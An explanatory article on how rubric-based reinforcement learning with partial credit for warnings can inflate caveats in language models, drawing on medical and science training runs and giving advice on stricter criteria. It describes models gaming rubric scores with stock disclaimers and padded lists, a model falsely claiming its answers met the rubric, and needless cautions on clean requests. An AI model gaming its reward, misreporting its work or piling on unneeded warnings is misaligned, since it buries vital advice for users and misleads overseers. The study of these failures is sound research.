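# Caveat inflation in rubrics that give partial credit for corrections

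## How a correction rubric gives points for flags

Caveat inflation is an increase in the warnings and qualifications in a language model's answers that is caused by how developers score the answers rather than by what users need. It can happen when developers grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and then train the model to score higher. Some rubrics include points for challenging a user who has made a mistake. If such a rubric also gives a few points for a warning that was merely useful, the model can easily raise its score by putting a warning in every answer. The answers get longer, and users have more trouble spotting the warnings that matter.

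A correction rubric scores whether the model was right to challenge what the user said or asked, or to leave it alone. A flag is any passage that warns, corrects, qualifies or challenges, and a caveat is a flag that qualifies the answer.

### Owed, advisable, unwarranted

Researchers have built test sets around several kinds of user mistakes. Some users make false claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of seven language models in five languages, used requests such as one from a student who asks for study resources and makes a false statement about the subject. Other users ask for help with a method that will not achieve their goal. *XYBench*, a set of 8,115 questions from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a baker who wants thicker frosting because it slides off the cupcakes, when the problem is that the cupcakes are still warm.

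The people who built these sets removed most of the doubt about whether a prompt contains a mistake. *Pushback in a Haystack* takes its false statements from multiple-choice exam items with one right answer each, and Ai2 threw out questions where a literal answer would largely have solved the problem. Ordinary requests haven't been filtered this way. A user who has never run further than 10 km and asks for a ten-week marathon plan may be overreaching, or may be young, fit and content to walk the last third. Two sensible graders could disagree about whether this user has made a mistake, and a criterion like "the model corrects the user's error" gives them no way to decide.

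So graders can ask how much the answer needs a flag instead of whether the user is wrong. A flag is owed if leaving it out is a fault, advisable if it helps but is optional, and unwarranted if it should not be there. Suppose a user wants a shopping list for a dinner, mentions a guest with a nut allergy, and plans to serve a marzipan cake. Marzipan contains almonds, so a flag is owed. For the would-be marathon runner, a note that beginners usually train for longer than ten weeks is advisable, because it helps but the answer still provides a plan without it. If a user asks to convert 200 grams of flour into cups, a reminder that some people cannot eat gluten is unwarranted, because the user only needs a number.

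Whether a flag is warranted depends largely on what is at stake. As a rough model, let $p$ be the chance that the user is mistaken, $L$ the loss if the mistake stands, and $c$ the time and attention the flag takes from the reader. The flag is worth having when $pL > c$. It is owed when $pL$ is far larger than $c$ and unwarranted when $pL$ is smaller. A 10% chance that the user has misremembered a film's release year doesn't justify a flag, but a 10% chance that the user is about to take two medicines that react badly together justifies a clear warning. Graders don't calculate this for each request, and $p$ and $L$ are guesses anyway. But the inequality explains why the advisable grade is awkward. That grade covers the cases where $pL$ and $c$ are close, which are the cases where we should expect graders to disagree most.

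### Criteria, weights and partial credit

A criterion is one line of the rubric, a statement about the answer that the answer either meets or fails to meet (some rubrics allow degrees in between). Its weight is the number of points it carries. The judge is the language model that decides whether the answer meets each criterion; some papers call it the verifier. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the score of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ as

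$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ criteria, $w_k$ is its weight and $s$ is the judge's mark on it. This is additive aggregation. Because the score is a weighted sum, an answer can lose points on one criterion and regain them on another.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant in which every criterion is marked 0 or 1, and criteria for things an answer should not contain can have negative weights. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids, and the result is divided by the total weight to give a score between 0 and 1. They also distinguish presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, from absence-based criteria, which reward it for being correct or for avoiding something. Points for a flag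 are presence-based, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can satisfy presence-based safety criteria by appending boilerplate disclaimers.

Partial credit means points for an advisable flag or for a weak version of an owed one. A yes-or-no judge can still give partial credit if the rubric's author splits the points between two criteria. In the shopping list example, an answer might earn 2 points for any caution about the dinner and 2 more for naming the error. "Marzipan is made from almonds, so pick another dessert" would earn 4 points, and "always check labels for allergens" would earn 2.

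There are decent reasons to give a vague caution partial credit, since it may lead some users to stop and check, and all-or-nothing scoring gives a near miss no more points than silence. But a weak flag often helps the user less than it appears to. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors who had included a false statement in a request for sources. Much of that pushback was indirect, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" instead of "is false", and 29.4% of all the answers mixed pushback with praise or confirmation of the same statement. A study with 300 crowdworkers then indicated that such ambiguous pushback may fail to correct what people believe. A generic caution would probably do worse because, unlike indirect pushback, it doesn't address the user's statement, though the study did not test that.

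Ai2's results show that an answer can include useful content without focusing on it. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, GPT-5 mentioned a fix for the user's underlying goal in 71% of its answers, compared with 67% for the top human answers. Only 41% of GPT-5's answers focused on that goal, while the human answers led with 55%. A rubric that checked only for a mention would therefore rank GPT-5 above the humans.

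A judge can also mark mentions most reliably. Two human reviewers checked Ai2's automated judge on 500 answers. They agreed with it 97.5–100% of the time on whether a solution appeared, but only 74.2–79.8% on what the answer emphasized. A rubric author who wants a dependable judge therefore has a reason to write criteria that check only whether a flag is there.

### A graded scale in use

BullshitBench, a public benchmark by Peter Gostev, grades corrections on a three-step scale. Its second version contains 100 nonsense questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, which use real technical terms but have no sensible answer. Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, a registry of such tests, lists the three labels. An answer counts as clear pushback (2 points) if the model rejects the broken premise, as a partial challenge (1 point) if it flags problems but still engages, and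 as accepted nonsense (0 points) if it treats the question as valid. According to Arena, a company that publishes model rankings, three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each grade every answer, and the final score is the mean of their grades.

A partial challenge thus earns half as much credit as clear pushback, but it earns none in the ranking that Arena displays most prominently, which sorts models only by their share of clear pushback. That share ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations.

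Arena puts the judges' agreement at roughly 80%. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent blog analysis without peer review, examined 8,000 of the published answers and found that much of the disagreement involved the middle grade. Claude gave that grade to 22.3% of answers and GPT-5.2 to 19.3%, but Gemini to only 5.2%. All three agreed on it for just 3.8% of answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.664 when Orbis treated the grades as plain categories, just below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for tentative conclusions. Whether a half-hearted correction earns its point therefore depends a good deal on which model is judging.

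The instructions to the judges are stricter than the label "partial challenge" might suggest. An answer that gives the user something to act on without challenging the specific incoherence is supposed to score 0. Orbis cites a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash remarked that this was not a standard legal term but built a way to score it anyway, and all three judges gave it 0. Orbis thinks this is too harsh, because the model did notice the problem, but concedes that a user who receives a method for measuring something meaningless may well leave believing in it. That concession seems to matter more for a correction rubric, because a flag is meant to help the user, and the model's noticing an error doesn't do that by itself.

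A clean prompt is a test request that contains no error and calls for no flag. BullshitBench appears to have none, since all 100 questions are nonsense by design and Arena's account of the method mentions no controls. A correction is therefore owed on every question, and the middle grade always stands for a weak version of an owed flag, never for an advisable one. A model that objected to every request would lose no points on this test. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for recommendation requests, does pair faulty requests with clean ones, and the 11 models it tested wrongly flagged only 24 of 4,400 clean requests.

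### From a score to a trained model

A flaw in the scale misleads people who read a benchmark ranking, but it changes the model itself when the scale is used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, answers requests, the judge scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the usual form, as Shan and Shao describe it, developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

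Mahmoud and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares every answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ has score $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean score of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Only the comparison counts, so an answer does not have to be good for training to reinforce it.

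In the earlier example of the dinner with the marzipan cake, suppose the shopping list itself is worth 6 points and the policy writes four answers. One names the almonds and scores 10, one has a generic line about allergens and scores 8, and two have no warning and score 6 each. The mean is 7.5. Training reinforces the specific correction most, because it scores 2.5 points above the mean, but it also makes the generic line more likely, because that answer scores half a point above the mean. If none of the four answers catches the almonds, and the scores are 8, 6, 6 and 6, the mean is 6.5. The answer with the generic line is then the best in the group by 2 points, so a policy that cannot yet find the error learns to write the generic line.

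Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A rubric score is such a measure. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a proxy objective because training pushes the policy to pass the rubric under one particular judge, which improves the intended quality only as far as that quality rises with the score. In their training runs, the score and the quality diverged.

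### Ten requests and three policies

A small invented example is enough to show the problem in numbers. A policy receives ten requests. Two of them owe a correction, like the dinner with the marzipan cake. Three make a flag advisable, like the marathon plan, and five need none, like the conversion of flour into cups. The rubric gives these points:

- 6 points for doing the task;
- 4 points for an owed correction if it is specific, or 2 if it is only a generic caution;
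- 2 points for any caution on a request where a flag is advisable;
- 0 points for an unwarranted flag, which therefore costs nothing.

Every policy completes every task, so each starts with 10 × 6 = 60 points, and their scores differ only because of flags. The silent policy never flags anything. The blanket policy adds the same cautionary passage to every answer without looking for errors. The selective policy flags only where it has found a specific reason to, and it makes one of the two owed corrections and raises two of the three advisable flags.

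| Policy | Tasks | Owed (2 requests) | Advisable (3 requests) | No flag needed (5 requests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 10 × 6 = 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Blanket | 10 × 6 = 60 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × 0 = 0 | 70 |
| Selective | 10 × 6 = 60 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 | 68 |

The selective policy raises three flags, all correct. The blanket policy raises ten, five of them unwarranted, and identifies no errors, yet it scores 2 points higher. Both policies get 4 points on the owed corrections, because two generic cautions score the same as one specific correction. The 2-point gap comes entirely from the advisable request that the selective policy missed.

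A flawless policy would earn 60 + 8 + 6 = 74 points, 14 of them for flags. The blanket policy earns 10 of those 14 without any understanding of the requests. The selective policy would tie it at 70 if it found the third advisable flag. To get ahead, it has to catch both owed corrections and at least two of the advisable flags.

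## Why caveats pay, and what training runs show

The blanket policy needed no skill to outscore a policy that found real errors. Little of this is specific to corrections. In a weighted sum, a point counts the same whether it was hard or easy to earn, and adding a caution is one of the easiest ways to earn one.

### The expected score of a caution

A policy does not see the rubric while it writes. It can only learn which kinds of sentence tend to earn points. If $p_k$ is the chance that its answer meets criterion $k$, with weight $w_k$, the expected score is

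$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, p_k.$$

The formula has no term for difficulty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and three other domains, illustrates this with a medical rubric, where correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water. Small models often get the clinical reasoning for that decision wrong, while almost any language model can already write the reminder.

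Ease also matters because GRPO can only reinforce what appears in the policy's sampled answers. This favors a generic caution over a correction that the policy rarely produces, as in the marzipan example.

Finally, the rubric deducts nothing for $c$, the time and attention that a caution takes from the reader. If an extra caution has a chance $q$ of earning $w$ points, it raises the expected score by $wq$. This is positive whenever $q$ is above zero, so a policy that maximises its expected score should add every caution that has any chance of matching a criterion.

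Suppose a user asks for help planning a hike, and the policy cannot predict which warnings the rubric's author had in mind. It adds ten, about weather, water, footwear and so on, each with a 0.2 chance of earning 2 points. The expected gain is 10 × 0.2 × 2 = 4 points, which equals the full credit for a specific owed correction in the invented rubric above. A policy that relied on finding the error, and succeeded half the time, would gain only 2 points on average. The user has to read all ten warnings, although on average eight of them earn nothing.

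*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this reasoning before any training. It edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in various ways and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, a rough measure of the noise. Naming an item from the checklist without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a risky test that the patient did not need raised the reward by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. If these changes add up, an answer that drops its key advice and names one extra item gains more than 6 points.

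However, naming only the general topic did not raise the score (−0.4). So a vague caution raises the score only if some criterion is loose enough to accept it. If the criteria require specific risks, the rewarded habit is listing many of them, as in the hiking example.

The argument so far concerns what the score rewards, and it doesn't prove that training will produce caveat inflation. Developers often add other terms to the reward, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so training runs are needed to check whether policies learn this behavior in practice.

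### Disclaimers in a medical training run

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, published the most detailed runs in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-generated rubrics. They trained on each subject once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers for evaluation only. On individual medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time and the strong judge 92.1%.

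Comparing the two judges helps separate judging errors from flaws in the rubric. A weak judge may give points for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, as GPT-4o-mini often did in these runs. A strong judge makes this mistake much less often, so if answers still get worse under one, the rubric is the more likely cause.

The team used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts to see what the medical rubrics rewarded. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest uncategorized. The table shows the share of each kind that answers met before and after training.

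| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Constraint (something must not appear) | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

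Scores rose most on criteria that call for safety disclaimers. A typical one requires the answer to advise seeing a healthcare provider before taking any action, which a stock sentence can do. Weighted, the rise on these criteria accounts for about 2.9 of the 13.5 points gained in the total score, or about a fifth, though they hold only a twelfth of the weight. Criteria for specific assertions, which require knowledge, hold six times as much weight but produced only about twice as much of the gain.

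The panel models then rated answers from the untrained and the trained model on scales from 1 to 7, without seeing a rubric. These ratings are for the medical run with the strong judge. The right-hand column is for the same model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Rating | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
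| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

For the safety row, the judges were told to give top marks for "appropriate caveats, no harmful guidance" and lower marks if important caveats were missing. Yet the safety rating on the medical prompts fell slightly after training, even though the answers met more than twice as many disclaimer criteria. The untrained model had already scored 5.76 while meeting only a quarter of those criteria, so the judges apparently did not mark answers down for lacking most of the disclaimers that the rubrics asked for.

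Pairwise comparisons show the same split. Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges without a rubric weren't quite neutral, because their instructions were to count false claims and mark down long lists with several errors. Those instructions are reasonable for medical answers, but they favor the untrained model's shorter answers.

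A better training judge reduced the problem but did not solve it. Compared with the weak judge, it cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. The science run came closest to parity, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

On HealthBench the pattern was milder. Safety hardly changed (+0.03), and the judges with and without a rubric picked the same winner in 58.5% of the comparisons that neither called a tie, compared with 27.8% on the medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. But the model had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases, so the milder result doesn't show whether training on a more balanced rubric would have produced a better model.

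The team also compared answers to the same prompt at successive stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Of the individual categories, safety disclaimers correlated most strongly with length (0.42). The share of claims that were wrong barely changed with the presence-based score, so the extra errors seem to arise mostly because the answers make more claims.

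Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not retrain the model with different weights or added penalties, and they trained each configuration only once. We also can't attribute the fall in quality to the disclaimers, because criteria about facts held 70.6% of the weight and probably led to much of the added text. The run is good evidence that disclaimers multiply when a rubric rewards them, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the disclaimers did.

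### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, found the same reversal with a newer model, a different training judge and three repetitions of each run. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub with an ordinary weighted sum, then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria concern decisions that matter for the particular user, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

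Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who tracked only coverage would have thought the model was improving. Answers grew from roughly 3,000 characters to 11,700. Appropriateness also fell in a model twice the size, from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the smaller runs and saved the model every 50 steps. Most of the decline came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9, and it ended at 23.8 after 300 steps.

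One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Under one criterion, the referral to emergency care must not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking help. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. This is the harm one would expect from caveat inflation, since the answer includes the necessary warning but a worried parent may stop reading before reaching it.

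The size of the drop in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main evaluation judge, but only 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. Coverage rose by 5.5 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17.7 with Doubao-lite. Both judges scored appropriateness lower than for the untrained model. The researchers also checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' own labels, and its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. That is decent for a judge, but the physicians' score also means that they often disagree with one another about what is appropriate.

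### Missing penalties or the weighted sum

The two groups agree about the pattern but disagree about its cause. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is missing penalties. A rubric writer can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might be bloated, tangential or subtly false. The rubric therefore has many criteria for what to include and few for what to leave out. If they are right, the rubric writer should add criteria that deduct points.

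*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss in appropriateness to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for missing the one decision that matters. The researchers tested this by changing how the criteria combined while keeping their wording the same. When a group of criteria earned points only if the answer met all of them, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score, it rose to 36.7. In both cases coverage was higher than under the ordinary sum.

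They also tried changes that left the sum alone, and these did much less:

- They tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and put a small negative weight on needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3.
- They made answers 42% shorter with a lower length limit, and appropriateness reached only 27.1.
- They added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A strong one brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than 2 points, so the model had learned little.

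The training data don't seem to be the cause either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, without using rubric scores, appropriateness rose to 66.3.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened and repeated the runs. But one result in their appendix supports the other side. They kept the weighted sum and added a single criterion to every checklist: whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping, and coverage rose slightly. The researchers don't count this as a separate remedy because the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' test. That is a fair reason not to make too much of the improvement, but it still means that a missing criterion accounted for a good part of the loss.

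The two explanations are compatible. A fault that no criterion covers doesn't lower the expected score. If a criterion does cover it but the scores are summed, the policy can still offset the penalty with enough easily earned points. When the researchers combined the extra criterion with the single overall score, appropriateness reached 44.1, higher than with either change alone but still 10 points below the untrained model. Both causes therefore probably contribute, but they may not explain the entire drop.

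Other work from 2026 divides along similar lines. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe a rubric score as measuring recall, the share of wanted content that an answer includes, but not precision, the share of the answer that is necessary and correct. This is close to the missing-penalties view. On medical RubricHub prompts, a model trained on recall alone beat its untrained version in only 10.6% of comparisons. With a reward for precision as well, it won 68.0%. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score fall systematically while the total rises. They blame both the way the parts are combined and qualities that the rubric leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026) treats defects in the rubric as the root cause and proposes repairing them before training.

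The dispute affects which repair the writer of a correction rubric tries first, but either account implies that easily written cautions will multiply.

### Domains where the trained model wins

Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers models trained for science, general dialogue and writing. For this comparison, four general criteria replaced the physicians' criteria: whether an answer puts the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids material that doesn't help, and separates what is well supported from what is uncertain. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. The percentages below leave out ties and cases in which a judge's preference changed with the order of the answers. The last two columns give the results of the editing test before training.

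| Domain | Change in appropriateness after training | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.3 | +18.9 |

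In writing, the trained model is better by every measure. In dialogue, both judges prefer it, GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly, and appropriateness falls mostly on the criterion about unhelpful material. In science, the judges disagree completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, yet when it checked the preferred answers for padding and repetition, at most 1% passed, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. It apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A reader might agree with either judge, depending on whether they wanted a broad survey or a direct answer.

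Part of the pattern fits the expected-score argument. The medical rubrics rewarded a bare mention most generously, and the medical answers worsened most. The science criteria often required a derivation, and in 195 of 300 cases naming an item left the reward unchanged. But the writing rubrics rewarded unrequested material almost as well as the medical ones did, and the writing still improved. The researchers have no firm explanation. Perhaps writing models work the extra material into the text, while medical models append it. The domains differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others had 27 to 32 positive ones. Four domains are too few to tell which difference matters.

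Mathematics provides another counterexample. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to the right answer without valid reasoning. Training with rubric rewards cut these jumps by 71%, from 175 cases to 50, and cases of neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Solutions got longer, and one milder category of error grew from 67 cases to 118. But longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24), so they weren't earning credit just for their length. A stock sentence is less likely to satisfy a judge who has to follow each step of a proof than one who looks for a disclaimer.

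That contrast has exceptions, because technical criteria can also encourage text that takes little work to write. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in rubric training increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. Whatever the subject, the effect seems to depend on whether the judge accepts a substitute for the work.

### From disclaimers to corrections

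Points for an advisable flag have the same features that made medical disclaimers multiply. They depend on whether the flag is present, and a model can earn them without understanding the request. The tendency predates recent rubrics. Shan and Shao point out that Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that trained models with a fixed list of written principles, produced boilerplate language when developers pushed the training too far.

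The gap in difficulty between a specific flag and a generic one may be even wider for corrections than for medical advice, because users who have made a mistake rarely signal it. Other differences may make the effect smaller. A correction rubric might have five criteria where a medical one has thirty, which leaves fewer chances for stray cautions to earn points. The ten cautions in the hiking example would earn much less if only one criterion rewarded a caution. An allergy warning after a unit conversion is absurd, while advice to see a doctor after a medical question seldom is, but none of the medical runs measured how often the trained model raised flags on prompts that needed none, which is what a correction rubric's author would most want to know.

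No one appears to have published a training run whose reward was a graded correction rubric. The closest is *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which used GRPO to train models to stick to the evidence when a user pushes for a different answer. Its reward adds points for resisting the pressure and following the evidence, and subtracts points for flattery and hedging. The penalty for hedging discourages caveats, so the run is a poor test of caveat inflation. It also covers users who press a view on the model, while a correction rubric often concerns users who have overlooked something.

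*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) scored models on a scale from 0 for strongly challenging the user to 6 for explicitly validating what the user said. It measured them after 40 GRPO runs, each of which emphasised or suppressed some value. Nineteen of the 20 runs that emphasised a value scored above the neutral baseline, and all 20 that suppressed one scored below it, although most of the individual differences lie within the margin of error. So training can shift a model along such a scale. But the runs did not reward models for their scores on the scale, so they cannot show whether a model rewarded for challenging users would learn to do so indiscriminately. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends rewarding truthful disagreement "when warranted", but does not test this in an experiment. The hard part of writing a correction rubric is specifying when disagreement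 is warranted.

The closest evidence on how models handle clean prompts comes from prompting rather than training. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) tested a general warning that a question might rest on a false premise, without saying which premise was false. On questions with valid premises, the warning hurt performance and made the model needlessly cautious, with fewer direct and confident answers. A training reward for flags would push in the same direction and be equally vague about where the error lies. Ordinary models almost never flagged the clean requests in *RPCBench*, so even a modest rise in false alarms after training on a correction rubric should be easy to see.

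## Writing criteria that a generic caveat cannot meet

Rubric writers can start by rewording the criteria that a stock sentence meets, such as RubricHub's requirement to advise seeing a healthcare provider. *OPD Before RL* reproduces a more demanding criterion from HealthBench, for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone and who wants to fix their posture. The answer loses 5 points unless it tells the user to seek professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or if numbness develops. "See a doctor if you're worried" shouldn't pass, because it names none of those symptoms.

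In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a criterion underspecified if an answer can meet its stated conditions and still fall short of what the criterion's author intended. In one of their examples, a rubric required a definition of convergence but did not include the correct one, and a wrong definition passed. After their method repaired the rubrics for one set of test questions, the better of two answers got the higher score 73.6% of the time, up from 62.1%. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the gain probably came from better criteria rather than more of them. These tests did not concern caveats, however.

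### Wording the criterion

Suppose a user plans to knock out the wall between the kitchen and the living room this weekend. They mention that the joists of the floor above rest on it, and they ask which tools to rent. The wall is holding up the floor, so a correction is owed. A hurried author might write "The answer advises checking with a professional." A better criterion takes four steps:

1. Name the specific error or risk. Here the user has missed that the wall supports the floor above. "Warns about structural risks" would be too loose, because any sentence about structural safety might pass.
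2. Require the consequence for this user. The floor could sag or collapse if they remove the wall without temporary support. A policy that adds the same passage to every answer can't include this, because it depends on what this user said about the joists.
3. Require the flag where the user will see it before acting, which here means above the list of tools. A definite position is better than a word like "prominently", since Ai2's judge agreed with people much less often about what an answer emphasized than about what it contained.
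4. Give nothing for general caution, and say so in the criterion, so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

The resulting criterion might read, "Before listing any tools, the answer states that this wall supports the floor above and that removing the wall without temporary support could make the floor sag or collapse. General advice to be careful or to consult a professional does not count."

The table grades three answers under both versions, with 4 points at stake.

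| Answer | Loose criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the tools, then adds "Renovation can be dangerous, so consider consulting a professional" | 4 | 0 |
| Opens with "Don't remove this wall yet. The joists rest on it, so the floor above could collapse without temporary support. Ask a structural engineer to size a beam first" | 4 | 4 |
| Opens with the same warning about the floor but doesn't mention an engineer | 0 | 4 |

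Under the loose criterion, the generic answer earns as many points as the best answer, while an answer that explains the danger earns none. An engineer would be useful here, so the author can add a separate criterion for telling the user to have one size the replacement beam. The generic answer fails that criterion too.

Criteria for advisable flags need to be just as strict, but should be worth fewer points. For the would-be marathon runner, "mentions that marathons are demanding" is too loose, but "notes that beginners usually train for longer than ten weeks, and that increasing the distance too quickly risks injury" is strict enough.

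This procedure requires the rubric's author to know the error in advance, so each prompt needs its own rubric or at least its own notes. Yang and colleagues require every criterion to be self-contained: it must state the facts a judge needs to check the answer. If many prompts share one rubric, the author can instead attach a note to each prompt describing its error, and award points for identifying that error.

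A strict criterion also gives no points for warning about a danger that its author overlooked. The wall might contain a live cable, and a warning about it would earn nothing. A catch-all criterion for "any other specific danger" would fix this but would reward the long list of warnings in the hiking example. It is safer to read some sample answers and add the missed dangers by name.

Strict wording doesn't completely prevent lists of guesses. A capable model could write twenty specific warnings, each with a consequence, in case one matches. The second step makes each guess harder to write, but penalties or length limits are still needed to discourage long lists.

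### How judges credit flags that are not there

Strict wording helps only if the judge applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their four training runs in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and all three panel models disagreed. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and wrote one sentence on why the judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into types. The three main types, with invented examples about the wall, are:

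- Partly met compound criteria (36.0%). The criterion requires several things and the judge accepts some of them. The answer says that the wall supports the floor but not what could happen, and it gets full credit.
- Implied content treated as stated (34.6%). The answer says "put up props before you start", and the judge infers that it has told the user that the wall supports the floor.
- Loose topical matching (29.4%). The answer remarks that structural safety matters in any renovation, and the judge accepts this because the subject is right.

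The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect limits of rubric judging in general rather than the weaknesses of one model. That seems plausible, though language models sorted all the mistakes, which may have made the proportions look more similar than they were.

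The first type is a problem for the strict criterion above, which puts three requirements in one sentence. Telling the judge to check everything is not enough. The judges already had instructions to give credit only if the answer met every part of a criterion, yet a missing part accounted for 32.9% of all the mistakes.

Yang and colleagues recommend criteria that each check a single requirement. The author could therefore split the 4 points:

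- 2 points if the answer states that this wall supports the floor above;
- 1 point if it states that the floor could sag or collapse if the user removes the wall without temporary support;
- 1 point if it states that this wall supports the floor before it lists any tools.

An answer with a full warning below the list would earn 3 points, and the generic answer would still earn none, because every criterion refers to what is wrong with this wall. If the last criterion required only "places a warning before the list of tools", a generic caution could earn a point just by being at the top. The drawback is that the first and last criteria now overlap, so an answer that misses the error fails both. Yang and colleagues advise against such overlap. Linking the criteria with a condition is another way to keep a generic caution from earning points.

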